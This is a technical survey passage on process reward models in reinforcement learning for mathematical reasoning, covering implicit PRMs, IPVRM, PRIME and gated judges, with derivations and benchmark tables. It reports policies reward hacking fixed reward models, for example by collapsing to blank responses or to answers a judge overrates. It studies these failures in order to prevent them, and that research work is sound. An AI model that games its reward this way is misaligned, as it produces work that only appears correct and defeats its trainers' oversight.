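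Tan and colleagues instead multiplied the judge's score by the verifier's label, so wrong responses earned nothing, and the collapse did not occur. However, this scored 46.7% on OlympiadBench, barely above the 46.3% with the label alone. Their own method adds two advantages, one computed from the labels of all the responses and the other from the judge's scores of the correct responses only, so a wrong response can't gain from a high score. Suppose two of four responses are correct, and the judge gives the rigorous one 1 and the sloppy one 0.5. The labels give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the judge adds +1 to the rigorous response and −1 to the sloppy one, so the totals are +2, 0, −1 and −1.

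This method reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench with the same fixed judge that had caused the earlier policy to collapse. At step 1,090, its accuracy was still close to its peak, while the policy trained on labels alone had fallen back to 43.0%. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than training on labels alone, so the judge's scores were informative. A larger judge with a finer scoring scale raised accuracy to 54.7%.

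Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, gate the PRM the opposite way, following a method called VeriGate. They use its scores only when every response to a prompt is wrong, since the verifier's labels give no update there. Their own PRM, RSP, allows for a later step to correct an earlier mistake. It estimates $p_t$, the probability that the reasoning after step $t$ contains no unresolved error:

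$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the probability that the step breaks sound reasoning, and $\beta_t$ is the probability that it repairs faulty reasoning. In the ticket problem, $p$ might be 0.95 before the step 3 × 4 = 15. If that step has $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.1, $p$ falls to 0.10. If the next step recalculates 3 × 4 as 12, with $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $\beta$ = 0.9, $p$ rises to about 0.9. The final $p$ can be trained on an outcome label, and the formula carries that signal back to the earlier steps. Gan and colleagues combined outcome labels with a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K.

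They trained Qwen3-4B with each of seven PRMs in this role, making one pass over 8,000 problems each time. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and each PRM's score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model locates the first error in a solution. Before training, the policy averaged 59.2% on the mathematics benchmarks.

| PRM used when every response is wrong | ProcessBench score | Policy accuracy |
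|---|---|---|
| None (verifier's labels only) | – | 63.0% |
| Trained on human step labels | 56.6 | 59.0% |
| Trained with the outcome label as every step's target | 37.6 | 62.9% |
| Step labels plus the PRM's own confident guesses | 2.1 | 61.8% |
| Step labels plus outcome labels on the last step | 61.5 | 63.1% |
| Model of the first error, with both kinds of label | 46.3 | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.5 | 63.3% |
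| RSP | 65.8 | 65.4% |

The PRM trained only on human step labels left the policy no better than before training, whereas the verifier alone would have improved it by four points. This happened even though the PRM was used only on prompts where the verifier contributed nothing. Three other PRMs also left the policy below the verifier-only result, and two left it at most half a point above.

RSP's 2.4-point lead comes from one benchmark, AIME, where it scored 38.9% against 23.3% for the verifier alone. The average over the other five benchmarks is 70.7% with RSP and 70.9% without it. This kind of gating should help on the hardest problems, because every response to them tends to fail. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the result needs repeating before it is strong evidence.

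### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels had been unsatisfactory and human labels did not scale. Third, including a PRM in the reward leads to reward hacking, so the team would have to use more computation to retrain it, which complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

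The later studies support much of this. The policies in the five studies found at least six ways to hack the reward, and most of the successes needed format rules or a verifier. However, the two mathematics models that finished 532 iterations on PRM scores alone are a small counterexample to DeepSeek's claim that hacking is "inevitable". The objection about defining a step is also somewhat weaker now, because token-level scores don't require one.

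DeepSeek has since accepted the burden of retraining in a different setting. Its *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) trains a model to write proofs, which have no final answer for a program to check. The reward comes from a learned verifier that grades whole proofs, and DeepSeek improved it with newly labelled proofs as the proof-writing model got stronger. The judge in Tan and colleagues' study uses a rubric adapted from *DeepSeekMath-V2*. For problems with checkable answers, DeepSeek's original argument against using a PRM still applies.

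### Stale, or weak from the start?

The next table lists the main cases. The measures of strength differ, so only some rows are directly comparable. "Best of 8" is the accuracy from using the PRM to choose among eight finished solutions.

| Fixed reward model | Strength before training | Verifier's part in the reward | When hacking appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Tiwari and colleagues) | ProcessBench 70.5 | None | Within 100 steps |
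| Human-labelled PRM (Gadetsky and colleagues) | Best of 8: 60.0% | None, or 10% of data | 30 to several hundred iterations |
| Unsupervised PRM (Gadetsky and colleagues) | Best of 8: 60.1% | None, or 10% of data | About 100 iterations with one policy, never in 532 with two |
| GPT-OSS-20B judge (Tan and colleagues) | Agreed with humans on 91% of responses | None | From step 300 |
| The same judge (Tan and colleagues) | As above | Judge scores only correct responses | Not in 1,090 steps |
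| PRM-CoT (*ScalePRM*) | ProcessBench 65.7 | None, but strict format rules | Not with those rules |

A PRM's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how well it will work in reinforcement learning, because benchmarks contain ordinary solutions and a policy soon stops writing those during training. Gadetsky and colleagues trained two PRMs that were equally good at choosing among finished solutions, but one failed far sooner. In Gan and colleagues' comparison, the PRM that scored 2.1 on ProcessBench did less damage than the one that scored 56.6.

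Staleness poorly explains the fastest collapses, because a fixed PRM gives the same text the same score throughout the run. A blank response would have scored about 0.65 on the first iteration, and the policy took only 30 iterations to learn this. The PRM had probably never seen a blank solution in training, so this was an error on new text, but it was present from the start. Scoring a few blank and one-line responses before the run would have exposed it. The format rules in *ScalePRM* closed a similar gap without any retraining.

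Changes in the policy's success rate don't explain any of the failures. Only the Skywork PRM estimated the chance of success, and the policy trained with it never got better at the problems. Most of the other reward models judged correctness instead.

The collapse that Tan and colleagues describe is the closest case to real staleness, because accuracy rose for 300 steps before the collapse and the judge had been reliable on the untrained policy's responses. Three human annotators graded 500 of those responses, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 91.2%. Agreement was 94.6% on the 332 responses with correct answers and about 85% on the 168 with wrong answers. The judge was therefore already less reliable on wrong responses, the kind it later gave top marks. Tan and colleagues did not repeat the human check on text from step 300 or step 600, so it is unknown how much of the collapse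 was due to unfamiliar text.

An up-to-date reward is not enough by itself. *ScalePRM* also tested rewarding each solution for agreeing with the majority of 16 solutions from the current policy. This reward could not become outdated, because the policy's latest responses defined it, but after 150 steps the policy was writing identical wrong answers. The fixed judge in Tan and colleagues' method stayed useful for more than 1,000 steps because the verifier decided which responses the judge could reward.

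None of these studies retrained its reward model during a run, so they can't fully separate the two explanations. Doing so requires training the same policy twice, once with the PRM fixed and once with it updated, as Cui and colleagues did for PRIME.

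## How can step rewards be learned from outcome labels alone?

Retraining a PRM during reinforcement learning takes a steady supply of labels, and the verifier provides only one per response. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed how to train a model, called an implicit PRM, on those labels alone and still get a score for every token. An implicit PRM computes its score by comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text, whereas an ordinary reward model is a language model with an extra output that predicts the score.

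### From one label to many rewards

The two models usually begin as identical copies. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps its weights while the other model, $\pi_\phi$, trains on outcome labels. The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. Yuan and colleagues used 0.05. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

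The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns this reward into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the response is correct. With an outcome label $l$ of 1 or 0, the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l)\log\left(1-\sigma(r(y))\right)\right]$$

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the reward splits into one part per token:

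$$r(y) = \sum_t r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The reward for a step is the sum over its tokens. Nobody has to mark where the steps begin and end during training.

The labels say nothing about individual tokens, so the differences between token rewards have to come from somewhere else. Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which each response moves the weights:

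$$-\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\left(l - \sigma(r(y))\right) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, except that the advantage is replaced by $l - \sigma(r(y))$, which is the same for every token in the response. The implicit PRM therefore learns to tell good steps from bad ones by averaging over many responses, as a policy does when it trains on outcome labels. But the PRM is a separate model, and it stores the result as a number for each token.

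### What the running sum equals

Let $q_t$ be the sum of the token rewards from the start of the response through token $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \sum_{i\le t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The right-hand side is an exponential average of the reward formula's scores over every way the reference model could finish the response from token $t$. The running sum gives the same number without sampling any completions, whereas *Math-Shepherd* samples eight for every step.

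Yuan and colleagues work backwards from the last token by induction, but a direct proof is shorter.

1. By the definition of the reward, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$.
2. That ratio is the ratio for the tokens through $t$ multiplied by the ratio for the remaining tokens.
3. All the completions share the tokens through $t$, so their ratio comes outside the average.
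4. The ratio for the remaining tokens averages to 1. The reference model writes a completion $z$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)$, and multiplying this by $\pi_\phi(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)$ leaves $\pi_\phi(z)$. Added up over all completions, these probabilities make 1.
5. The whole average is therefore the ratio for the tokens through $t$. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the sum of their rewards.

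Suppose that $\beta$ = 1, that a response has two tokens, each either "a" or "b", and that the reference model gives each option a probability of 0.5 at each position. The trained model gives "a" a probability of 0.8 as the first token and, if the first token is "a", a probability of 0.9 as the second. The token rewards are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 and log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588, so the response "aa" has a reward of 1.058.

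The other way to continue from "a" is "ab", which has a reward of 0.470 + log(0.1/0.5) = −1.139. The exponentials of the two rewards are 2.88 and 0.32. The reference model writes each continuation half the time, so the average is 1.6, and log 1.6 = 0.470, which is the first token's reward.

### Is the running sum a Q-value?

In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the expected return after taking a particular action and then following the policy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that $q_t$ is a Q-value, but their proof supports only a weaker claim.

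The proof needs only that probabilities add up to 1, so the identity holds exactly even for a model trained on random labels, an untrained copy of the reference model (where every reward is zero), or a badly outdated implicit PRM. The identity averages the model's own reward, so the running sum estimates success only as well as that reward does. The completions in the average also come from the reference model, and the current policy may finish the same prefix correctly far more often.

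The average is also unusual. In the example, the plain average of the two rewards is −0.041, but the running sum after "a" is 0.470. The sigmoid of that sum is 0.62, whereas the reference model's chance of success from "a" would be 0.49, the average of the two finished responses' sigmoid scores (0.74 and 0.24), if those scores were accurate.

Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ always lies between the average and the maximum of the rewards. For a given set of rewards, it approaches the average when $\beta$ is large and the maximum when $\beta$ is small. They consider this an advantage over *Math-Shepherd*, whose hard labels tend to be too high and whose soft labels are too low when the completer can't finish a hard problem. A value in between could be more accurate, but the bounds again concern the model's own rewards, so they don't guarantee that $q_t$ is close to the real success rate.

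Under stricter conditions, the log-ratio has an exact meaning. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that if a policy is optimal for its reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model, $\beta$ times the log-ratio for a token equals that token's advantage. Reading the ratio as the reward itself also requires that the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state, as when a model writes a solution without interruption. If tool outputs or a user's replies enter the text, extra terms remain and the ratio no longer recovers the reward. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, also object that the log-ratio form holds only under certain assumptions.

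An implicit PRM satisfies the optimality condition by definition, because the optimal policy for its reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is $\pi_\phi(y)$. Comparing how many problems the trained model and the reference model solve therefore tests the reward. If the reward tracked correctness closely, the trained model would solve more.

Yuan and colleagues ran that comparison to see whether a good scorer is also a good solver. The reference model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 45.2% of MATH-500. The scoring model solved 28.6% after cross-entropy training and 25.8% after training with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which raises the reward of a correct response relative to a wrong one. Training moved probability away from correct answers, likely because it lowers the probability of the wrong responses in the data and shifts that probability to other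 text that no verifier has checked. A policy trained hard on this reward alone would move towards the same text, so using the reward without a verifier is risky.

### A ceiling on the scores

The identity also limits how high the scores can go. Before the first token the running sum is zero, so $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ must average exactly 1 over the reference model's responses to a prompt. Yuan and colleagues do not draw the consequence, but Markov's inequality supplies it. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach $k$ at most a fraction $1/k$ of the time, so

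$$P_{\text{ref}}\left(r(y) \ge c\right) \le e^{-c/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ = 0.05 and $c$ = 0.15, the right-hand side is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. At most 5% of the reference model's responses to any problem can therefore have a reward above 0.15, which corresponds to a sigmoid score of 0.54. If the reference model solves a problem 90% of the time, a calibrated PRM would score its responses 0.9 on average, but the implicit PRM has to score at least 95% of them below 0.54.

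Low scores have no such limit. For a score of 0.1, $\pi_\phi$ must make a response about $10^{19}$ times less likely than the reference model does. In a 400-token response, this requires cutting each token's probability by only 10%, and $\pi_\phi$ can do this for any number of wrong responses. For a score of 0.9, $\pi_\phi$ must make a response $10^{19}$ times more likely, which is possible for only a tiny share of what the reference model writes. The implicit PRM can therefore give low scores to wrong responses but can almost never give high scores to right ones.

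The limit applies to fresh samples. The model can memorise a long response from the training data and then score it highly, because any single long response has such a small probability. The limit is also looser for responses unlike the reference model's, so it matters most when the reference model is the policy that wrote the responses being scored.

The ceiling doesn't reduce ranking accuracy, because the scores can still fall in any order below it. But reading the sigmoid output as a probability of success is misleading, especially on easy problems.

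### Choosing among finished solutions

Yuan and colleagues tested implicit PRMs by using them to pick the best of several solutions. They trained the PRMs on eight solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to each of 33,000 maths problems, labelling the solutions by checking them against the known answers. They compared the cross-entropy loss with DPO and two other losses from preference learning, NCA and KTO. Three language models then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, and the PRM chose the solution whose lowest step reward was highest. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions.

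| How the solution was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single solution, with no choice | 39.1% |
| Probabilities from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.8% |
| Implicit PRM, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| *Math-Shepherd*, retrained on the same problems | 47.8% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Best public PRMs tested | 49.1% |
| Implicit PRM, NCA loss | 49.4% |
| Implicit PRM, DPO loss | 50.4% |

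The cross-entropy version, the kind PRIME uses, scored 0.6 points higher than *Math-Shepherd*, or three problems out of 500. This difference is too small to show that the cross-entropy version is better. But *Math-Shepherd* took about 39 times as much computation to produce, so the implicit PRM is preferable even if the two perform equally well.

Well over half of the improvement over a single solution comes from preferring text to which the untrained model assigns high probability. Training on outcome labels adds 2.6 to 4.6 points for the three better losses. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found that they could drop the reference model from the DPO version when choosing solutions, without losing accuracy.

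With candidates from the strongest generator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the cross-entropy version's accuracy also fell, from 70.6% with four candidates to 67.2% with 64. A larger pool offers more chances to pick a response that the PRM overrates. The DPO version's accuracy stayed at about 72%.

Cross-entropy is still more practical during reinforcement learning because it can use any labeled response, whereas DPO needs a correct and a wrong response to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues found that a reward model trained with cross-entropy on a single response per problem still improved results for all three generator models. Balancing the data so that each problem had equal numbers of correct and wrong responses raised the cross-entropy average to 49.0%. Randomly discarding responses to balance only the dataset as a whole lowered it to 47.8%.

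Yuan and colleagues also tried adding step labels. Starting from the DPO version, they ran a second stage of training on labels from their version of *Math-Shepherd*, which raised the rewards of steps labelled good and lowered those of the rest. The average over the nine settings went from 50.4% to 50.1%, which is evidence that noisy automatic labels add little to what outcome labels already provide. It is weaker evidence about careful human labels, and the researchers caution that a better training method might have made use of the extra information.

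Results from other groups are less favourable. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on nine sets of agent tasks, including online shopping, household simulations and text games. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged 52.7 points without a reward model. Using an implicit reward model to choose the best of five attempts raised the average to 54.7, while an explicit one that had learned the value of intermediate states from tree searches raised it to 61.5. On one set of planning problems, the implicit model's choices eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew.

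The implicit model's effect seems to have depended on which policy generated the text. On SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, it raised the score of a fine-tuned policy, the kind that had produced its training data, from 66.6 to 70.6. It lowered the score of the original policy, without fine-tuning, from 48.5 to 35.4. The explicit model improved both policies. The two tests used different versions of SciWorld, so the policy may not be the only cause.

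Razin, Lin and colleagues give a possible explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They find, through theory and experiments, that implicit reward models rely more on superficial features of the tokens than explicit ones do, and typically generalise worse, even on text like their training data. This is plausible because an implicit reward is a sum over specific words, so writing "hence" instead of "so" changes the score directly even though the mathematics is the same. An explicit model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole text, which can be nearly identical for the two versions.

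### Supervising every prefix

The most direct objection to the implicit PRM is that training compares only the total reward with the outcome label, while reinforcement learning uses the individual token rewards. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this leaves the credit for each token "weakly identified", because many ways of dividing up the total fit the labels equally well.

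In the two-token example, the trained model could give "aa" probabilities of 0.9 and then 0.8 instead of 0.8 and then 0.9. The total reward would still be 1.058 and the loss would be the same, but the token rewards would be swapped. The two models would differ only in how they score other responses, such as "ab". If training determined the reward of every possible response, the identity would also determine every token's reward. In practice, training covers a handful of responses per problem, so a token's reward depends heavily on how the model generalises to unsampled completions. Gao, Chen and colleagues warn that credit may then go to formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

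Their remedy, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains it on every prefix. The score for the prefix that ends at token $t$ is the running sum divided by its length, $\bar v_t = q_t/t$. For a response of $T$ tokens with outcome label $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPVRM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,l\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-l)\log\left(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\right)\right]$$

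Every prefix gets the label of the finished response. In the ticket problem, the same first step is labeled 0 in a solution that ends in 31 dollars and 1 in a solution that ends in 28. If solutions that begin this way succeed half the time, the best score for the prefix is 0.5. With enough data and no margin $m$, the model would learn each prefix's probability of success under the policy that wrote the responses.

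The margin pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful prefixes further apart but makes them less well calibrated. Gao, Chen and colleagues set the margin to 5 and $\beta$ to 10. Removing the margin lowered their smallest model's score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first error, from 39.1 to 37.0.

This closely resembles a critic, which also learns the chance of success from each prefix and assigns credit by changes in its estimate. However, IPVRM trains the average per token, $\bar v_t$, to predict success, but credits each token with the change in the running sum, $q_t - q_{t-1}$, which is the same log-ratio that an ordinary implicit PRM uses. If $\bar v_t$ stays at 2 throughout a response, the estimated chance of success never changes, yet every token earns a credit of 2. Gao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the credits are not differences in probability.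 To limit such effects, they subtract the average credit over all four responses to a prompt and divide by the standard deviation.

They trained IPVRM and an ordinary implicit PRM on responses from four small models, then used IPVRM in reinforcement learning, where its credits supplemented the verifier's labels. The table gives ProcessBench scores for the two reward models, then the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks under different training methods. The last column adds DistRL, which makes further use of IPVRM's scores during training.

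| Base model | ProcessBench, implicit PRM | ProcessBench, IPVRM | Accuracy, verifier only | Accuracy, PRIME | Accuracy, IPVRM | Accuracy, IPVRM with DistRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

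IPVRM locates errors better with all four models, though its lead shrinks from 13.7 points on the smallest to 3.4 on the largest. Part of the lead may come from handling a new format better, because the training solutions had labelled sections and the ProcessBench solutions did not. IPVRM's best score, 45.6, is far below the score of over 70 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on step labels. At choosing among finished solutions, IPVRM and the implicit PRM nearly tied on Qwen3-8B, at 46.8% and 46.7%. Supervising every prefix therefore helps most with judging steps, where the objection implied it would be weak.

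A further experiment, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, supports the same reading. Giving late prefixes more weight in the loss made the smallest model better at choosing finished solutions, and giving early prefixes more weight made it better at finding errors.

In reinforcement learning, IPVRM with DistRL beat PRIME by 0.9 to 3.3 points. PRIME beat the verifier alone on the two Qwen models and did slightly worse on the two Llama models. The rival team that ran these comparisons used small models and four responses per prompt, and gave no measure of variation between runs. Differences of a point or less are weak evidence, especially on a model that solves under 5% of the problems, but the 3.3-point lead on Qwen3-8B is more substantial.

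A more controlled comparison changed only the reward model. With Qwen3-0.6B, the verifier alone gave 14.5%. Adding credits from the implicit PRM lowered this to 13.3%, while adding credits from IPVRM raised it to 16.3%. With Llama-3.2-1B, adding credits from the implicit PRM raised the result slightly, from 4.2% to 4.5%.

### Crediting tokens that the policy did not write

Ordinary reinforcement learning updates only the tokens in the sampled response. An implicit reward model gives a score to every token in the vocabulary at every position, because one pass through a language model produces probabilities for all of them. DistRL (Distribution-Level RL) uses these extra scores. At each position, it also updates every token to which the policy gave a probability of at least 0.1, with an advantage of

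$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y'\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

for a candidate token $y'$. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the current batch, which serves as the reference model. Using the original model as the reference instead lowered the average from 16.7% to 15.2% on Qwen3-0.6B and from 4.8% to 3.8% on Llama-3.2-1B.

On average, only 1.33 tokens per position reach the threshold, so most positions have just one candidate and DistRL can add little there. This is consistent with the small gains of 0.1 to 1.4 points over the same reward model without DistRL.

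Gao, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the credit for a single token predicts success. They cut responses to MATH-500 problems at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and had the policy finish each one once. Across the 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's credit and the outcome was 0.02. The running sum did better, ranking a successful branch above an unsuccessful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

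A high correlation would be surprising, because a single completion is a noisy measure and one token rarely decides the outcome of a long solution. Still, the result undercuts the claim that implicit rewards pinpoint the important tokens. Gao, Chen and colleagues describe the credits as a local signal that steers the policy towards text the reward model scores highly. The signal is only as good as those scores, so they keep the verifier's label in the update.

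### Keeping IPVRM current

IPVRM learns the success rates of the policy that writes the responses, and these rates change as the policy trains. Its developers therefore update it during reinforcement learning, using each batch's rollouts and outcome labels. When they simply continued its training on Llama-3.2-1B, the reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a fixed reward model. They attribute this to unbalanced labels, since most responses to an easy prompt are correct and most to a hard one are wrong.

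Two changes stabilised training. Both use $\mu$, the share of correct responses to a prompt. The first weights each correct response by $1-\mu$ and each wrong one by $\mu$, so that correct and wrong responses have the same total weight. If three of four responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.25 and the wrong one gets 0.75. The second adds the prompt's log-odds of success, $\log(\mu/(1-\mu))$, to every prefix score before the sigmoid.

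Adding the log-odds also makes the ceiling on the scores less restrictive. The ceiling applies to IPVRM too, and dividing by length makes it as tight at token 200 as $\beta$ = 0.05 does, and tighter at later tokens. A reward model identical to the reference would otherwise predict a 50% chance of success for every response. With the log-odds added, and ignoring the margin, it predicts the prompt's success rate, so the log-ratio only has to express how a prefix differs from the average.

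Either prefix scores or balancing alone kept the reward model stable on Llama-3.2-1B, and using both worked best. On Qwen3-0.6B, the policy reached 14.7% accuracy with an ordinary implicit PRM updated online. With the same training method, switching to prefix scores raised accuracy to 15.4%, and adding balancing raised it to 16.7%.

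## How does PRIME train the policy and the reward model together?

In PRIME, Cui and colleagues initialize the policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model from the same language model. The policy and the PRM then train on the same responses and outcome labels, while the reference model keeps its original weights.

### Preparing the model and the problems

The main experiments start from Eurus-2-7B-SFT. Cui and colleagues made this model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate written examples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 230,000 solutions written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At each step of a solution, the model picks one of seven actions, such as VERIFY to check for errors or PIVOT to change strategy. They kept many datasets with known answers out of fine-tuning because the verifier would need those answers later.

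Reinforcement learning then used 457,000 maths problems and 27,000 programming problems. Clean data matters more here than in ordinary training on outcome labels, because a wrong reference answer both makes the policy less likely to repeat a correct solution and teaches the PRM to score that solution badly. Cui and colleagues dropped problems that needed a diagram or a proof, and rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones to make lucky guesses much less likely. They also had strong maths models try each problem five times, and kept only problems where the attempts agreed with each other and with the reference answer. This filter probably removed some very hard problems along with the faulty ones.

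### One iteration

Each iteration has eight steps.

1. PRIME draws a batch of 256 prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, or 1,024 in total.
3. The verifier labels every response.
4. A filter removes prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
5. The PRM and the reference model process the remaining responses, which gives every token its log-ratio reward.
6. The PRM trains on the same responses, using the cross-entropy loss and the outcome labels.
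7. The token rewards from step 5 and the outcome labels are combined into an advantage for every token.
8. The policy trains on these advantages with PPO's clipped loss.

The next iteration begins with the new policy and the new PRM. The main settings are as follows.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| $\beta$, the scale of the token rewards | 0.05 |
| Learning rate of the policy | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate of the PRM | 10⁻⁶ |
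| Batch size for training each model | 256 |
| KL coefficient | 0 |
| Reference model | The starting model, with fixed weights |

Many methods use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. Setting its coefficient to 0 turns the penalty off.

### The prompt filter

PRIME keeps a prompt if the policy's accuracy on it is between 0.2 and 0.8. With four responses to a maths problem, accuracy can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the filter removes exactly the prompts where all four responses are correct or all four are wrong. The policy could not have learned anything from the verifier's labels on those prompts.

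The filter does change what the PRM can do, because it removes prompts where every response is wrong, the only prompts on which Gan and colleagues used their PRM. On maths problems, PRIME's process rewards therefore always act alongside labels that distinguish correct from wrong responses. Programming problems may be an exception. If four programs each pass 60% of the tests, their average label is 0.6, but each has an outcome advantage of zero.

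Four responses give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A problem that the policy solves 50% of the time passes the filter 88% of the time, compared with 34% for a problem it solves 10% of the time and 8% for one it solves 2% of the time. Filtering also makes hard problems look easier, because it removes the groups with no correct response. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, an average of 29% of the responses that pass the filter are correct.

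The filter gives the PRM a more even mix of correct and wrong responses, which Cui and colleagues list as one of its purposes. It balances responses less strictly than the method that stabilised IPVRM, since a prompt can still have three responses of one kind and one of the other. They tested the filter with outcome rewards only, without a PRM, and found that it made training much less noisy. That test could not show whether the PRM benefits.

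### Scoring and updating the PRM

When training begins, the PRM and the reference model are identical, so their log-ratio is zero for every token. The first iteration of PRIME is therefore the same as ordinary RLOO with outcome labels. The PRM starts to affect the policy only after it has trained on at least one batch, and its influence then grows.

In the gradient of the reward model's cross-entropy loss, each token has a weight of $\beta\,(l - \sigma(r(y)))$. At the first update the reward is zero, so its sigmoid is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, each token in a correct response gets a weight of 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.025, and each token in a wrong response gets −0.025. A program that passes 60% of its tests gets +0.005 per token, and one that passes exactly half has no effect.

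By default, PRIME scores each batch with the PRM before training the PRM on that batch, which Cui and colleagues call the single-forward setting. Their prose description puts the update first, but their pseudocode and default setting follow the order given here. The PRM that scores a batch was therefore last trained on responses from the previous iteration's policy, so it is one policy update behind.

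"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" also tests a double-forward setting, which scores the responses a second time after the PRM update and uses the new scores. The PRM's ranking accuracy rose, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same. The higher accuracy is unsurprising because the PRM had just trained on the labels of the responses it was scoring. Scores that partly repeat those labels would add little to an advantage that already includes the labels.

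### The advantage of each token

For token $t$ of response $i$, Cui and colleagues add the process and outcome advantages like this:

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|}\gamma^{\,s-t}\left[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_\phi(y^j)\right] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_o(y^j)$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the PRM's reward, $r_o$ is the verifier's label, $K$ is the number of responses to the prompt (four), $|y^i|$ is the length of the response, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The first part varies within the response, while the second is the ordinary leave-one-out advantage, which is the same for every token. PRIME calculates the two parts separately because mixing the raw values could make training numerically unstable.

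Consider a response of only three tokens with rewards of 0.02, −0.03 and 0.04. It is correct, and one of the other three responses is correct too, so its outcome advantage is 2/3. With a process baseline of zero and no discount, the advantages are:

| Token | Reward | Sum from this token to the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.697 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.677 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.707 |

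The update makes all three tokens more likely, including the second, which has a negative reward. The process rewards change the size of these increases only slightly. In real responses their effect can be much larger because it accumulates. If the PRM gives each token of a 1,000-token response a probability 2% higher than the reference model does, the response's total reward is about 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.02 = 1, which equals the difference between a correct and a wrong label. The constant $\beta$ therefore both scales the PRM's predictions during its own training and sets the weight of the process rewards in the policy's update.

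### Which baseline?

The printed formula has a problem because $r_\phi(y^j)$ is the reward of a whole response, summed over its tokens, and the formula subtracts the average of these sums from each token's reward. If the other three responses each had 400 tokens with an average reward of −0.01 per token, each would total −4. Subtracting −4 from the reward of each of the three tokens in the example would raise the first token's advantage by 12, and the verifier's 2/3 would hardly matter.

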